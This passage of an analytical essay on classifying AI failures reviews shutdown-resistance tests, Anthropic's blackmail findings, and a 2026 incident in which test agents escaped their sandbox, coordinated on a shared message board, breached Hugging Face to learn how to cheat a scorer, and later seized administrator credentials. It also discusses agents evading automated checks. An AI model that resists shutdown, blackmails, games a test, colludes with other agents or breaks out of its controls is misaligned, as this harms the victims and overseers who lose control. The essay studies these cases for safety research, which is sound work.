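(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 5%.

The team accepts that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a different setting. Ambiguity also seems to explain some models' behavior better than others'. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that in Palisade's tests, a user's instruction to comply with shutdown reduced avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The paper interprets most of the other models' results as evidence against widespread resistance.

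Some models may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had been told to expect a shutdown message and still didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. A similar problem arises in the test by Azarm and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 took alerts for tricks.

People commenting on the Google DeepMind study disagreed about what it meant for instrumental convergence. One thought the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, but had given more weight to a clear instruction. In that case the underlying problem would remain, because developers can't write an instruction against every useful but unwanted action. Another thought the results could be explained by models avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, without training having given them a general tendency to preserve themselves.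 The first commenter replied that the general tendency could come from a model applying the same reasoning to more and more tasks.

A division by power-seeking can count both kinds of model as power-seeking, because keeping the ability to act is a way of keeping power, even if the model does so only to work on the next maths problem. But the two kinds would need different precautions. Waiting until the task is finished should be enough with the first kind, and all three models did comply at that point, but it might not be enough with the second.

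Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls "agentic misalignment" tested more serious behaviour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, including through blackmail and corporate espionage. They did so when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

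Blackmail involves planning and gives the blackmailer power over someone, so these results fall on the dangerous side of most of the divisions. But they came from scenarios that researchers designed, so how often models blackmailed someone in them isn't an estimate of how often they would in real use, where Anthropic knew of no cases at the time.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations; without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too; and some future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim and give some support to the second. The third needs further evidence about what a system would do if resisting shutdown would lead to such a catastrophe.

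### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and some of the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

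METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

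Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, some had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject these answers.

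METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. It is hard to explain why they kept going without saying that they wanted a passing score and were wrong about how to get one. On Dennett's account, this is good reason to treat them as having a goal.

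METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers wanted the benchmark's solutions. The two accounts differ on which information mattered most, but in both, the agents wanted information that would help them with the test.

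Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their run or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn about the scorer. This makes the breach hard to explain by self-preservation. The goal also depends on whether we look at one agent or the whole group. An agent that ends its own run is no longer trying to finish its task, but its group is still trying to pass the test.

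The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their assigned task. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but this rarely made much difference. So the breach fits what Shah and colleagues call misalignment much better than what they call a mistake.

It also complicates the idea that long-running systems will mostly fail at random. Individual agents tried all sorts of things, some of them disastrous for their own runs, but over 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. Sharing made this possible. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a certain way to cheat. With 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

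1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%,

and the rest can then copy it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers from o4-mini reduced its random errors. Copying whatever works has the opposite effect, because it spreads one lucky discovery to everyone. This is adversarial optimisation, and here the agents doing the searching also knew that they were trying to get past a check.

### What later reports changed

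The scoring may have encouraged the agents to cheat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in *Fortune*, describes an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing result whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, an agent that can't do the task gets 0 for admitting it, but its expected score from cheating is q, its chance of getting away with it, so cheating is the better choice whenever q is above 0.

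Suppose instead that an agent loses 4 points when someone catches it. Cheating is then worth

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4,

which is better than 0 only if q is above 80%. This is the kind of change in incentives that Carlsmith describes, although it helps only if the scorer can detect cheating and the agents respond to the penalty.

Training may have contributed too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company had trained the main model while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. Some of what looked like a plan in July may have been a habit that had worked during training. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove the benefit of cheating and see whether the agents stopped.

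OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both descriptions fit the events, but the first suggests stronger barriers around the agents, and the second suggests changes to how OpenAI trains them. The company plans to do both, which seems right because the two explanations are compatible.

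### Four cases side by side

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI system did much of the work, as in the breach, but people set the aims. Two other cases help to show what each division leaves out: the stock market's flash crash of 2010, and a hypothetical power-grid agent from Shah and colleagues that overloads a line through ignorance.

In this table, a property counts only if it helps to explain the harm.

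| Case | Agency | Goal-directedness | Planning | Power-seeking | Something works against the safeguards | Social process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition | Yes, the agents | Not for this breach alone |
| Espionage campaign | Partly | Yes, but people set the goal | Shared between people and AI | Possibly, by the people | Yes, the people using the AI | No |
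| Flash crash | Depends on the account | Probably not | Probably not | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Overloaded power line | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The breach counts as planned even though the plans were often vague. METR found that agents often couldn't explain how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful. But the agents also assigned each other parts of the work and prepared for later steps, which is close enough to planning by Carlsmith's standard.

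Whether the breach had a social cause depends on how broadly we describe it. OpenAI could have prevented this particular breach. The Next Web reports that staff noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May, and that after another alert on 27 June, they decided the test didn't need to stop. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. If we ask about breaches of this kind in general, better testing at one company would not remove the danger from the others.

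The espionage campaign is hardest to place on agency and planning. An AI system that carries out much of an attack must choose many small steps itself, but people decided the attack's purpose. If we count the people and the AI as one system, it had a goal, made plans and worked against its victims' security. If we count only the AI, the goal came from outside. The campaign is therefore a real example of the mixed case, in which software supplies the skill to carry out people's strategy. The people may have wanted information for the power it would give them, but that is different from an AI system seeking power for itself.

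In the flash crash, the trading programs acted quickly and without a person approving each order, so they had some of the characteristics that Chan and colleagues associate with agency. They would fail the stricter tests, and the crash could happen without any of them having it as a goal. The conclusion about safeguards became less certain in 2015, when US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by manipulating the market with large orders he planned to cancel. If they were right, someone was breaking the rules that day, although the size of the fall still depended on how other traders and programs reacted.

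The power line case is easy to classify because the agent's goals and plans don't explain the error. It falls on the "no" side of all six divisions. This tells the grid's operators very little, because none of the columns includes the useful fact that the agent lacked a maintenance record.

If we weight the four cases equally, the share attributed to agency depends heavily on the counting rule. It is 100% if we count every case that involves something we could call an agent, and 25% if we count only the breach, the one case that the AI system's own agency clearly explains. We can't use either figure to estimate how likely a future catastrophe is to involve agency.

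### Whether unauthorised access counts as power

The breach is the clearest example of a case that is classified differently under different divisions. The agents planned to get unauthorised access and bypassed safeguards to get it, but they seem to have sought it in order to finish a task. Whether the 100 agents whose motives METR examined count as power-seeking depends on the definition used.

| What has to be true of the agent | How many of the 100 count |
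| --- | --- |
| Its main motive was power | About 10 at most |
| It wanted infrastructure or credentials among other things | 66 |
| It exceeded its authority | 100 |
| It ended up with access to Hugging Face that was hard to take back | 0 |

Roughly 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The first figure is the remainder. The last figure is zero because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

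The second row fits the usual definition best, because it includes power that an agent wants only as a means. An agent that takes someone's credentials to improve its test score is doing, on a small scale, what instrumental convergence predicts. But it may have no use for the credentials after the test, so we can't infer that it would try to keep power for years.

We know less about whether the agents would have given their access back when asked, because nobody asked them; Hugging Face locked them out. METR quotes a few agents that noticed the lockout and decided to wait or to tell the others. On the same day, though, agents on the message board went back to attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator credentials there. They may not have been resisting the people who shut them out of Hugging Face, but the group kept looking for another route after losing that one.

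### Limits on extrapolating to more capable systems

We hear only about failures that someone notices and reports. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, then publicly reported 27. IBTimes UK notes that these weren't all successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. If the figures are right, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents, and the rest may not divide between accidents, planning and power-seeking in the same proportions.

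Even a complete list of known incidents would omit failures that a system hid well. METR found that agents often discussed how to evade automated checks but very rarely discussed hiding from people. That is somewhat reassuring, but METR would have found the same thing if its search had missed better-hidden cases. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A far more capable system might hide better from both the people and the software checking its work.

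None of these systems had a realistic chance of gaining power over humanity, so the fact that none of them tried tells us little. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system would seize power if it were easy. Such a system might still make no attempt in 99% of the situations where it had no hope of success, while a safe system would make none in 100% of them. After seeing no attempt, we should lower our estimate only to

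(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%.

The same reasoning applies to the conclusion Hägele and colleagues drew about industrial accidents. Their models answered questions and fixed programs, and none of those tasks offered them near-absolute power. The experiments could show that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer, but not what a system would do if it were offered such power.

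Developers could learn more from tests in which taking power looks easy and safe to the system. Such a test would have to resemble the real world closely to be convincing, and it would need very secure barriers in case the system tried to take power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking a test, and OpenAI had believed its barriers would hold.
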